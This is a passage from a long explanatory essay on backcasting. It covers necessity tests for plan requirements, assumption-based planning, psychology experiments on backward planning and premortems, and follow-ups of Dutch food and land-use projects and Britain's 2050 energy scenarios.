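Later procedures divide the work differently. Mattias Höjer's version has four steps and ends with the path, so it has no separate step for impacts. Kishita and colleagues describe another that ends with an evaluation of the scenario. It uses logic trees, diagrams that break a goal down into the conditions for reaching it. A short guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) starts from a future that participants have already developed. They brainstorm the changes it needs, test and refine them, and choose one pathway for an action plan. This suits a workshop, but it's hard to see how a group could calculate anything like the two-year deadline in an afternoon.

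### Testing an entry by removing it

The country now has a long list of things that are supposed to happen, and some of them will be helpful but not necessary. To test an item, the analysts remove it, leave everything else in place, and ask whether the end state still follows.

Suppose the list includes an advertising campaign for electric cars. If parliament bans petrol cars anyway, the fleet becomes electric without the campaign, so the campaign isn't a requirement. Next they remove the power lines that connect the wind farms to the cities. The wind farms can't deliver their electricity, cars and heat pumps have to run on power from gas, and emissions stay well above 20, so the power lines are a requirement.

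But they pass it only for a country that relies on distant wind farms. So the analysts must also ask whether the country could reach the end state without the lines, for instance by building nuclear stations close to the cities. If it could, only the wind pathway requires the lines.

The test can also give the wrong result when a plan includes backups. Suppose the plan includes both the ban on petrol cars and a tax high enough to stop people buying them. Either would be enough without the other, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that the country needs neither. The entry should read "a ban or a sufficient tax", which passes the test.

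To remove a requirement, the analysts have to suppose that it is false. If they only erase the power lines from the page, most readers will go on imagining a future that has them. The test can't reveal a requirement that nobody has listed. To look for missing requirements, the analysts can suppose that every listed requirement is met and the country still emits 50 units, and ask what went wrong.

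### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

The removal test closely resembles one that researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan and look for its underlying assumptions. They count an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. By this definition, "our long-range weapons will be effective" was important to the doctrine they studied, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they weren't. "The Army will fight alongside other nations" was not, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing for it, because the doctrine would stay the same if the Army fought alone.

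In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing". He calls them vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period could overturn them. An assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable is the most likely source of a nasty surprise.

Dewar's test applies to the plan, while the backcaster's applies to the end state. If the country has planned around wind, the power lines are load-bearing, because without them it would need a new plan. But the end state doesn't require them if nuclear stations could supply the power instead. A team needs to know which losses would force it to change its plan and which would put the end state out of reach under any plan.

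For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the planners prepare three things:

- A signpost is an event or figure that shows the assumption is failing. For the power lines it might be "landowners and councils have approved less than half the route by year 5".
- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. Parliament could shorten the approval process.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure. The government could reserve sites for power stations near the cities.

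A good signpost gives people time to act. National emissions would be a poor signpost for the power lines, because emissions might stay on track for ten years while the country closed its oldest coal plants, and by then it would be too late to build the lines on time.

In the Army study, Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions underlying the doctrine, 15 that the planners had stated and 8 that they had not. In the sample of these that the researchers published, only the unstated ones were arguably important by their definition. The sample is small and the researchers judged importance themselves, but it suggests that checking a plan's official list may be the least useful part of examining its assumptions.

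Dewar also describes how an organisation loses assumptions it once wrote down. A plan succeeds and becomes routine, and people forget what it depended on. After a while nobody can question the assumption because everybody accepts it. Sometimes people leave an assumption out on purpose. Dewar and colleagues cite an Army planning document that took for granted that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. They advise planners not to shorten the list on their own authority, and to have leaders approve the omission of any important assumption. This makes somebody responsible for the omission, but it won't help if the leaders themselves want it.

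There is little evidence on how well the method works. Dewar admits it's difficult to count the surprises the method has prevented, and offers cases from practice instead. In late 2000, Dewar and colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed it would be prudent to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so. Dewar concludes that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

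### Why a shorter list looks better

Suppose the country has settled on wind power and has five requirements: the power stations, the power lines, the electric vehicles, the heat pumps and the savings in industry. Experts give each an 80% chance. If the five are independent, which means that meeting some of them makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of meeting all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

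An official writing a two-page summary then deletes the power lines from the list. With four requirements left, the vision appears to have a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But the plan still needs all five, including the power lines, which nobody has built. Its chance of success is still no more than 33%, and it may be lower if the original list was incomplete.

The official can raise the apparent chance of success most by deleting the hardest requirement. If the power lines had only a 30% chance and each of the other four requirements still had an 80% chance, the chance of meeting all five would be 12%. Deleting the lines would raise the apparent figure to 41%, but deleting one of the others would raise it only to 15%. The official may not intend to mislead anyone. A paragraph about planning disputes makes a summary less hopeful, and it's easy to decide that the details can wait.

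Real requirements are seldom independent. If all five depend on the same government, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of meeting them all could be as high as 80%. If they compete for the same money, the chance could be lower than the 33% that independence would give. In principle it could be zero, because each requirement fails in 20% of possible futures, and if no two failed together, those failures would cover all of them.

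The chance of meeting all five requirements can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one, no matter how the requirements affect one another. This is because the country can't meet all five without meeting that one. If the power lines have a 30% chance, a 41% estimate for the whole plan is too high.

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is. Someone who wants a plan to look hopeless can divide it into 20 steps, give each an 80% chance and get a total of about 1%. That total is too low if success at one step makes the next more likely, or if some steps have substitutes. The remedy is to estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and to count a group of substitutes as one requirement. Most readers won't make these corrections, so a plan with two listed requirements will seem safer to them than one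 with five, even if the list is shorter only because the team did less work.

### Faults in the finished list

A common fault is to set milestones that restate the goal. If the goal is to cut emissions to 20 units by year 40, "Emissions fall to 45 by year 20" is just that target worked out for an earlier date. It's a useful check on progress, but it doesn't specify any action. "The last coal plant closes in year 12" is a better milestone because the closure would cause some of the fall.

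Participants find this sort of distinction hard. At Lake Peipsi they argued over whether treating waste water was an action or a milestone. The answer can depend on wording, since "set up education programmes" sounds like an action and "education programmes set up" sounds like a milestone. Van Vliet and Kok suggest that future workshops drop the two labels, which seems right as long as somebody still asks what each entry would change.

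Another fault is to include a step without saying who must take it. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes the SCENES workshop for Europe as a whole. The organisers asked participants to specify why, how, when, for how long, what and who. Participants were very specific about when and for how long, but gave much less detail on who, how and what. The format may explain this, because a timeline on a wall has a place for dates but not for who is responsible. Participants may also have known too little to give more detail. Those in the Crimean workshop said they didn't know enough about the available policy instruments to feel sure of their strategies.

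The participants also found it difficult to reason backward. An organiser of the workshop on the Narew, a river in Poland, had to keep reminding people to do it, and one participant said it would be easier to go in chronological order because 2015 was easier to imagine than 2040. A group that slips into working forward tends to list what it can start now and give the least attention to the requirements closest to the end state.

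Teams also mistake the pathway they chose for the only one. Choosing a single pathway, as the New Zealand guide recommends, makes sense when a government needs an action plan, but the team should keep a record of the others and of when each would close. For example, a pathway that uses the reserved power station sites closes when the government sells them. Van der Voorn and colleagues recommend using backcasting to explore several pathways and the possibility of switching between them.

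### Robust backcasting

A team that considers several pathways may still assume the same outside conditions for all of them. Robust backcasting tests the effect of that assumption by having participants work backward from one end state several times, under different outside conditions each time, to see which of their steps still work.

The SCENES participants first wrote four stories about Europe up to 2050. In "Economy First", markets dominate and governments regulate little. In "Fortress Europe", crises lead the continent to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency. In "Policy Rules", Europe relies on EU policies that work poorly until climate change hits hard. In "Sustainability Eventually", people slowly move to local, greener ways of living. In January 2010, 35 people, about half of them researchers and other project staff, met in Paris for three days and split into four groups.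 Each group took one story as fixed and worked backward from the same goal of sustainable water management, supply and use.

The groups produced 243 entries: 92 actions, 80 milestones, 44 obstacles and 27 opportunities. Kok and colleagues then looked for elements that would hold in all four worlds, using the groups' own judgments, a final discussion and a comparison of the timelines. They listed 15 and concluded that none was fully robust. For example, new technology appeared in every backcast, but the groups meant very different things by it. Only raising public awareness came out of all three analyses.

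The recurring obstacles are a better guide to requirements than the robust elements, because an action can help in every world without being indispensable in any. An awareness campaign probably does some good anywhere, which may be why it ranked first, but Europe might have clean rivers without one. All four groups said there was too little money, and Kok and colleagues, in their comparison, also identified weak governance as a key obstacle in every world. These obstacles suggest two requirements, that somebody pays for the work and that an institution has the power to carry it out. It's hard to see how Europe could reach the goal if either were missing.

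Robust backcasting can also weaken the goal. Each group adapted the end point to its own scenario, and Kok and colleagues read the results as sustainable water supply "as far as possible" once economic interest was safe, in Economy First, or people's security was, in Fortress Europe. The groups may have been realistic about what those societies would accept. But a goal that gives way to economic interest requires much less than one that doesn't, so a list of requirements for the weaker goal will be too short for the stronger one.

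All four groups thought the timetable of the Water Framework Directive, the EU's main law on water quality, was too optimistic, whereas the stories had been more hopeful about it. Having to set out the steps may have made people more sceptical on this point. But some of the people differed between the two stages, and Kok and colleagues treat the difference in views as a contradiction that another workshop would have to resolve.

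Van Vliet and Kok report on ten further SCENES workshops, nine local and one for the Baltic region, which together identified 59 robust strategies. They also mention a Swedish test in which Åsa Svenfelt and colleagues checked proposed environmental actions against four possible futures. The vast majority of the actions would work only in the two futures with strong government regulation. Someone who had backcast in only one of those two futures could have listed the actions without noticing that most of them depended on strong regulation.

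Two of the ten SCENES workshops used only one world, partly because they ran short of time and partly because the participants regarded Sustainability Eventually as the only desirable future and didn't want to work with the others. Only one of the two groups later discussed how its strategies would fare in the other worlds.

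## What experiments show about planning backward and imagining success

Participants in the SCENES workshops found it hard to reason backward, so it matters whether doing so reveals anything that ordinary planning would miss. Psychologists have tested this, though mostly on students planning an essay or an evening out. Backcasting combines working in reverse order with treating an outcome as if it had already happened, and experiments can separate the two.

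### Planning in reverse order

People tend to think they will finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. One cause seems to be that people imagine each step leading smoothly to the next, with no interruptions. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, suspected that working through the steps in reverse would disrupt this smooth sequence and make people more likely to think of obstacles. They describe their four experiments as the first empirical test of the technique.

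In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to plan backward from the end, forward from the start, or with no instruction about direction. Participants then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish and rated how likely they were to have difficulties. The effect sizes below are the difference between the backward planners and everyone else, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

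| Task | Participants | Predicted time to spare (backward / forward / no instruction) | Effect on time to spare | Effect on expected obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined: getting ready for a date | 232 students | 31 / 43 / 45 minutes | −0.35 | 0.43 |
| Imagined: a 12-page paper due in two weeks | 136 students | 2.3 / 3.4 / 3.8 days | −0.50 | 0.37 |
| Real: a project due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 / 3.9 / 4.0 days | −0.41 | 0.02 |
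| Real: a project due within two weeks | 187 adults online | 2.6 / 4.1 / 3.3 days | −0.35 | 0.19 |

Backward planners predicted a later finish in all four experiments. The effect on obstacles, which matters more for backcasting, was clear only when the task was imaginary. The paper's summary of effect sizes overstates this effect. Its entries for the last experiment, including 0.43 for obstacles, are almost identical to those for the first, apparently by mistake. The last experiment's own averages give about 0.19, which is the figure in the table. With that correction, the average effect on obstacles across all four experiments falls from 0.33 to about 0.27, and the average for the two with real projects is only about 0.1.

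Wiese and colleagues can't say why the effect faded. Real projects vary more than an imaginary date, which makes any effect harder to detect. The format also changed, from a timeline that participants filled in one box at a time for the imaginary tasks to a list typed into a single blank space for the real ones. A backcasting workshop with a timeline on the wall is closer to the first format, which may be worth keeping, but nobody has tested the format separately.

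Backward planners may also predict later finish times simply because they start by thinking about the deadline, and people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they consider. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole effect, because participants wrote out a full plan before predicting anything. This explanation is harder to dismiss for the real projects, where backward planners did not reliably list more steps or expect more trouble.

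In the last experiment, the researchers also recorded when people finished. Among the 125 people who completed their projects, forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early but finished 2.0 days early. Backward planners had expected 2.8 days and finished 2.6 days early, so their optimism had almost disappeared. Wiese and colleagues attribute this to the backward planners' more cautious predictions. But the group with no instruction had made nearly the same prediction, 3.0 days, and finished only 1.8 days early. Most of the difference in optimism between those two groups came from the backward planners finishing sooner. With about 40 people in each group, neither the difference in predictions nor the difference in finishing times was statistically significant on its own, so backward planning may have made people more realistic, more prompt, or both.

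Research on motivation fits the idea that backward planners are more prompt. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, felt less time pressure, performed better and had higher expectations of reaching their goals. It attributed their motivation to a clearer view of the tasks required. The paper's five studies involved about 300 university students in total, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*.

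A backcaster wants a clear view of the required tasks, but higher expectations are a more doubtful benefit. *Trying to Get Ahead?*, an Association for Psychological Science article about this research, suggests that people who start from the goal assume their efforts succeeded, while those who plan forward have to think about what might stop them. That is nearly the opposite of what Wiese and colleagues proposed. Both could be partly right, since a student can expect to finish an essay later and still feel more confident of finishing it. If so, a backcast would produce a better list of steps but less attention to whether people can take them.

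### Explaining an outcome as if it had happened

Prospective hindsight means explaining a future outcome as though it had already happened. Collins explains in *The premortem* that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred with people who considered that it might occur. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Supporters of prospective hindsight usually cite this paper and say it showed a 30% improvement.

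The psychologist Gary Klein turned the figure into a stronger claim in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the article that popularised it. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 has given 30% more, but their ability to identify correct reasons has not improved if the extra three are trivial or wrong.

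The 1989 study also compared a certain outcome with a possible one, so it is not evidence for working in reverse order. It may still support backcasting, because participants in a backcast take the end state as certain. They might give more reasons for a clean lake in 2050 if they suppose that it exists than if they ask whether it could. Some of those reasons will be lucky breaks or conditions that help but aren't necessary, so somebody still has to pick out the requirements.

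Klein's premortem applies prospective hindsight to failure. A leader presents the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person independently writes down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all of them are on a list, which the project manager uses to strengthen the plan.

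In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing algorithms for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. At least one person had noticed the unmet requirement, but before the premortem the team had no occasion when it was polite to raise it.

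Later tests have mostly favoured the premortem, although they measured different things:

- Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone.
- Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Independent judges scored the results, and the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed.
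- Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, had 52 army cadets work in teams on six field exercises. They committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military procedure, and planning took no longer.

The torpedo experiment is the most informative of these for backcasting. The scenario came from a real case in which the planners had missed some serious risks, so the judges could check whether each team found them. The premortem teams found them more often. Most of the other experimenters measured confidence or counted reasons. A drop in confidence is welcome if people were overconfident, but it doesn't mean they found the right problem.

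Peabody's other experiments suggest that the premortem's advantage depends on what it is compared with. In one, 72 people assessed their group's plan for an engineering task, and a premortem produced no more reasons than asking for the worst case. In another, with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more. Simply asking people to think about the worst may therefore provide some of the same benefit.

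### Imagining failure and imagining success

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared assuming success, as a backcast does, with assuming failure, as a premortem does. They gave 53 students a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Some students imagined that the plan had failed and listed reasons why, some did the same for success, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, with a large effect size of 0.81. Those who imagined success did not differ from those who did the unrelated task.

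The experiment averaged fewer than 20 students per condition, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of imagining success. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found a similar contrast in a much larger sample of 2,345 people, who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, setting themselves health goals or solving anagrams. People who imagined a bad result and explained it became less confident than people who imagined a good one.

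When they imagined failure, people also listed more causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, while imagining success led them to give more credit to their own skill and effort. Imagining failure did not make them more likely to do extra research or take other steps to improve their results. A planning team could make the same mistake if it blamed its plan's imagined failure on a recession and a hostile neighbour, and overlooked its own ministry's failure to draft a law the plan needed.

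Imagining success can reduce people's energy. In 2011 the psychologists Heather Barry Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen published four experiments on positive fantasies, in which people pictured an idealised future, such as a coming week in which everything went well. Afterwards they had less energy than people who had negative or neutral fantasies, or who questioned whether the future would be so good. The experiments measured energy partly by asking people and partly through systolic blood pressure, which rises as people prepare for effort. The researchers think people who fantasise about a pleasant future enjoy it in advance, so they feel less need to work for it.

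In 1998, Shelley Taylor and colleagues distinguished between imagining an outcome and imagining the process that leads to it. Students who pictured themselves studying did better in an exam than those who pictured a good grade. *Fearing the Future* (2017) cites this work as evidence that visualising a desired outcome encourages people to pursue it, but the work conflicts less with the research on fantasies than that citation suggests. A backcasting exercise resembles the fantasies if it stops after describing a desirable future, and is more like imagining the studying if it goes on to the steps.

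Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the desired future and then immediately imagines the main obstacle in the present. People who start with the obstacle don't get the same benefit. Mental contrasting makes people more committed if they expect to succeed. Those who don't tend to give up the goal, which can be sensible if it is out of reach.

Researchers often combine mental contrasting with if-then plans, in which people decide in advance how they will respond to a particular situation. A student might decide, "If my friends invite me out on Thursday, I'll suggest Saturday." Gollwitzer, who helped develop the theory of if-then planning (*The Goal Concept*, 2018), reviewed 94 tests of such plans with Paschal Sheeran in 2006 and found an average effect size of 0.65 on reaching goals. A 2021 review of 21 studies that combined the plans with mental contrasting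 found an average of about 0.34. These techniques have the most evidence of any in this area, but that evidence concerns individuals pursuing their own goals.

### Why a vivid future seems likelier

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Carroll argued in 1978 that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, and that an event comes to mind more easily when they have just imagined it.

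Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and offered a broader explanation. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume that it happens. They then interpret the evidence in light of that assumption and look for more evidence that fits it, and some of their confidence remains after they drop the assumption. Koehler also found that people become less overconfident when they have to consider how things could turn out differently.

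This is awkward for backcasting, which begins by assuming that the end state has arrived. Each condition that participants add makes the whole future harder to reach, because all the conditions must be met, but it may also make the story more vivid and so easier to believe. A team could finish with a longer list of requirements and more confidence that somebody will meet them.

Writing a future as history may also invite hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one "knew it all along". *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, describes how knowing an outcome can narrow attention to a single cause and make people overconfident. A participant looking back from 2050 might settle on one breakthrough as the explanation and stop looking for others. However, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (Silverstein, 2025) points out that researchers had long assumed, without showing,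 that hindsight raises confidence in later decisions.

### From a student's essay to a whole society

Nobody in these experiments planned for a society decades ahead, and theory gives conflicting predictions about how much backward planning would help with that. Wiese and colleagues note that people think about distant events in simpler terms, which might make backward planning most useful for such events. They also cite evidence that breaking a task into parts, which is much of backward planning, helps less when the task is far off.

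A more basic difference is that a student planning an essay already knows it needs a library visit and a bibliography, so planning in reverse only has to bring those steps to mind. The SCENES participants in Crimea lacked that kind of knowledge about policy, and they couldn't have gained it by thinking in a different order.

Working back from a distant future also means predicting what people will decide along the way, which may include the choices of several parliaments that don't exist yet. People are bad at predicting even their own decisions. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty in which most participants failed to anticipate their own later choices and use them to make better decisions in the present.

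Doing a premortem in a group probably doesn't ruin the exercise. Keysor and colleagues found no difference in confidence between students who did one alone and those who did one together, although they tested only 43 people. Peabody found that groups came up with more solutions than individuals did. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that overconfidence was also widespread among roughly 2,000 national security officials, and that two minutes of training significantly reduced it. Since the training is so short, workshop organisers have little reason to leave it out.

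The evidence favours asking people for obstacles over expecting backward planning to reveal them. Wiese and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which people told to consider possible problems did not change their predictions, perhaps because they didn't want to believe the problems applied to them. Telling people that the plan has already failed makes the problems harder to dismiss. Organisers should probably ask each person for only a few reasons for the failure. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) studied students' expectations about a real exam and found that thinking of 12 ways to fail can have the same effect as thinking of 3 ways to succeed, because people take the difficulty of coming up with 12 as a sign that failure is unlikely.

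The case for asking who acts is more indirect. If-then plans, which tie an action to a person and an occasion, work for individuals. The people who blamed luck in premortems might have given more useful answers if asked what they themselves had failed to do. Looking back may also make it harder to see who was responsible. Burns, Caruso and Bartels found in three studies that the same act seems less intentional in the past than in the future, so participants who imagine themselves in 2050 may see a reform as something that happened rather than something a government chose. No experimenter has tested whether asking "who?" corrects this in a backcast. An easy test would be to have each participant write down, before anyone speaks, why the end state never arrived and whose decision, or failure to decide, was to blame.

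## What became of the requirements in energy and sustainability planning

Some backcasts are now old enough to check whether the requirements they identified were met, but few researchers have done so. Among hundreds of papers on the method, Kishita and colleagues found only a few systematic comparisons of projects. *Backcasting scenarios for Finland 2050 of low emissions* (Heinonen and Lauttamäki, 2012) describes an exercise for the Finnish Prime Minister's Office and calls published experience of backcasting in policy "quite rare". The fullest follow-up comes from the Netherlands.

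### Three Dutch projects, five to ten years later

In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist (2007) followed up three participatory backcasts about food and farming, interviewing participants and tracing which activities had received funding. Two of the projects were part of the government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, and the third was the Dutch nutrition study in SusHouse. Quist had worked on one of the three and run another, so the follow-up was not independent, but Quist doesn't flatter either project.

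The Novel Protein Foods project ran from June 1994 to December 1996, after a feasibility study in 1993. Some members of the National Council for Agricultural Research opposed any study of alternatives to meat. The council accepted the topic only after long discussion, and after the organisers had replaced the name "alternative protein sources" with one that sounded more neutral. In the project's end state, protein foods from plants and microbes would replace nearly 40% of the meat the Dutch ate by 2035, with an interim goal of 5% by 2005. (TU Delft's lecture slides put the 40% in 2040.)

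That 40% depended on a forecast about eating habits. The researchers thought the new foods could replace half of all processed meat, such as sausages and mince, but no steaks or similar cuts. They expected those cuts to fall from 55% to 25% of the market over 40 years, leaving processed meat with 75%, half of which is 37.5%. If eating habits had stayed the same, processed meat would have had only 45% of the market, and the new foods could have replaced 22.5%.

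The project team worked back from the end state to draw up an agenda with seven groups of activities. Most of the groups covered research, education, marketing and product development. The last covered regulation and social measures to help the new sector grow and the meat sector shrink.

Research fared best. The Profetas programme ran from 1999 to 2004 with about 3 million guilders (€1.4 million) and nearly 50 people, but its researchers abandoned the 40% goal and concentrated on one crop, the green pea. Companies were less dependable. Boekos, the main Dutch producer of vegetarian foods, had joined several research projects, but a meat company bought it in 2001 and ended all its non-meat work. In 2004 DSM postponed the launch of an ingredient it was developing from mould, because a supermarket price war had made meat so cheap. The most prominent new product was Valess, which the dairy company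 Campina launched in 2005 with a €3 million campaign. It replaces meat, but its protein comes from milk, whereas the end state called for non-animal sources.

Government support also faded. The Ministry of the Environment had promoted meat alternatives, but in 2001 responsibility for food consumption moved to the Ministry of Agriculture, which then neglected them. By 2004 agriculture officials thought the alternatives had received enough support and could be left to the market. Quist attributes this partly to the officials' growing awareness that the alternatives might compete with meat.

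Sales of meat alternatives were growing by 10 to 15% a year, but their share was still below 5% when Quist finished the study, so the Netherlands had missed the interim goal. Researchers and companies had taken up the parts of the agenda that offered them grants or products to sell, but none of the follow-up activities Quist lists was a measure to shrink the meat sector, the part that would have cost livestock farmers money.

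The project's fixed objectives also excluded discussion of simply eating less meat, which some participants had wanted. The Profetas researchers later restored this requirement, concluding that Dutch consumers should ideally eat a third less protein, replace another third with plant protein, and get the rest from extensively produced meat.

The household nutrition project, which ran from 1998 to 2000, left much less behind. Its participants developed three visions: intelligent kitchens; eating out and shared food services; and local, green food. Some of them then wrote proposals to continue the work, including two that each asked for €450,000. None of the proposals won funding, and the visions faded away. Some products the participants had imagined appeared anyway. Siemens, for example, sold a front door that could accept food deliveries when nobody was at home, though it had no connection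 to sustainability. Counting such products as successes of backcasting would credit it with other people's work.

The third project concerned Winterswijk, a farming district near the German border where intensive livestock farming had polluted the air and water. In the desired future, the same land would serve several purposes, such as grazing, nature, recreation and drinking water. Backcasting showed that the necessary technologies, organisations and institutional arrangements were lacking, and the project produced nine proposals for supplying them.

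The province of Gelderland took over in December 1997, on condition that the other parties stayed involved, and eventually contributed about €5 million in money and staff time. The agriculture minister praised the programme in public but gave it no separate budget, so it could not start until late 1999. All the proposed projects then received funding, though often less than planned.

The results were mixed. Fourteen farmers tried multifunctional pastures and fields, and in late 2006 they and others won funding to continue, but not to expand as they had hoped. The company Nutreco built a pig stable that was much less innovative and less environmentally friendly than the original design. A plan to turn grass from nature areas into animal feed failed because the grass contained too little protein. The programme had also neglected the economics of multifunctional farming, including how to pay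 farmers for looking after the landscape. Other districts had set up funds for this, but in Winterswijk a group of farmers and estate owners only began working on one in early 2007. This gap would probably have been noticed much sooner if someone had removed "farmers can earn a living this way" from the list of requirements and asked whether the end state still followed.

### Why some of the Dutch work lasted

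Quist compared the protein and land-use projects, which had considerable follow-up, with the household project, which had almost none. Senior people in government or business protected the two successful projects, and individuals championed the vision in their own networks. Their participants contributed money or substantial working time as well as attending workshops. Both projects focused on a single vision and put a lot of effort into follow-up, while the household project had three visions and focused on academic methods.

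Participants' influence over the visions, which advocates of participation value, made less difference. Participants in the household project had considerable influence over the content of the visions, but the project led to little follow-up. In the other two projects, only small groups of key people had that much influence. All three projects matched Quist's five-step method reasonably well, so using the method was not enough to secure follow-up.

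The comparison can't show which factors mattered most, because it covers only three projects and the successful ones each had a budget of around €2 million, ten times that of the household project. Money could explain much of the difference, since it pays for champions' time and interests senior officials. Quist also found that most of the later activities depended on public funding and would probably not have happened without it.

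The preference for a single vision conflicts with the advice to compare several end states. A single vision may make it easier to recruit people to meet its requirements. The land-use project is an example of a possible compromise. Its vision was one of four from the same workshops, and the organisers then developed each vision in a separate project with its own participants.

Follow-up is a generous measure of success, since a research programme counts as a result even when it has dropped the original goal. The subtitle of a later article on this work, "from vision to niche" (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011), describes the outcome well. After five to ten years, the two successful projects had produced clusters of small activities, but neither had changed how the Netherlands as a whole ate or farmed.

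The clearest success was outside Winterswijk. Consultants from the land-use project applied the same idea of using land for several purposes when they helped plan the Noordwaard, an area beside the river Nieuwe Merwede that would take in water during floods. Quist notes that implementation was easier there than in Winterswijk because politicians considered flooding urgent, river safety rules were already in force, and the water ministry had a considerable budget.

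### Britain's four energy systems for 2050

The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, developed its scenarios between 2000 and 2005. Mander and colleagues wanted energy systems that would cut Britain's carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, including emissions from international aviation and shipping, which the government's version of the target left out. They calculated that emissions had to fall from 165 million tonnes of carbon in 2002 to about 65 million.

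They drafted eight end states and asked 20 specialists whether these were credible and different enough from existing scenarios. Four remained, with energy use ranging from roughly half to roughly double Britain's level at the time, which was about 170 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe). The table gives energy use in Mtoe, each equal to about 11.6 billion kilowatt-hours.

| End state | Energy use in 2050 | Main changes for which participants worked out a pathway |
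|---|---|---|
| Red | 90 Mtoe | More public transport, less driving, efficient buildings, hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Blue | 130 Mtoe | Hydrogen for transport, companies that sell energy services, much less energy use in buildings |
| Turquoise | 200 Mtoe | More runways, more nuclear power, biofuels for transport, more railways |
| Purple | 330 Mtoe | Nuclear power on a very large scale, with new sites and licensing, and new infrastructure |

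At a second workshop, another 20 people worked backward from the end states. They first identified "critical factors", the changes in technology, behaviour or infrastructure that each end state needed by 2015 and 2030, and deliberately left policies out. Next they broke the most important factors down into smaller changes, then asked which policies would bring those changes about. This order makes it harder for participants to start with a favourite policy and then look for a reason to adopt it. The participants didn't have time for every factor, so the researchers completed the remaining pathways themselves.

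All four end states met the same target, a 60% cut, so anything listed for only some of them was not a requirement of the target itself. Nuclear power was a critical factor in Blue, Turquoise and Purple but not in Red, where people used much less energy. Hydrogen for transport appeared only in Red and Blue.

The cut is still required, and it is now larger. The Climate Change Act of 2008 made it a legal duty to reduce emissions of all greenhouse gases by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised this to 100%, after subtracting removals. The Act also requires the government to set emissions limits, called carbon budgets, for successive five-year periods, and it created an independent committee that reports on progress every year.

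Emissions have fallen quickly. According to the government's provisional figures, greenhouse gas emissions within Britain in 2024 were 54% below the 1990 level. The Climate Change Committee, which also counts international aviation and shipping, put the fall at about 50%. Emissions of carbon dioxide alone, including aviation and shipping, were roughly 90 million tonnes of carbon. By that measure, Britain had made about three quarters of the Tyndall cut in less than half the time.

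Most of the reduction came from electricity. A tax on carbon made coal uncompetitive, subsidies paid for wind farms, and in 2015 ministers announced that they would end coal power by 2025. The last coal station closed in September 2024.

Progress on the other critical factors was much slower. In 2015 the government cancelled a £1 billion competition to build power stations with carbon capture, and at the end of 2025 Britain still had no commercial plant capturing and storing its emissions. Also in 2015, the government dropped a standard that would have made all new homes zero-carbon from 2016. Installations of home insulation fell by more than 90% after the main subsidy schemes ended in 2012. Hinkley Point C, the first new nuclear station in a generation, won final approval in 2016 and is still under construction.

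Hydrogen hardly reached the roads either, but this did little harm, because carmakers turned to batteries. By 2024 about a fifth of new cars sold in Britain were fully electric. If the government had treated hydrogen as indispensable and paid for a national network of filling stations, much of that money would have been wasted. The underlying requirement was vehicles that don't burn oil, and hydrogen was one way to meet it.

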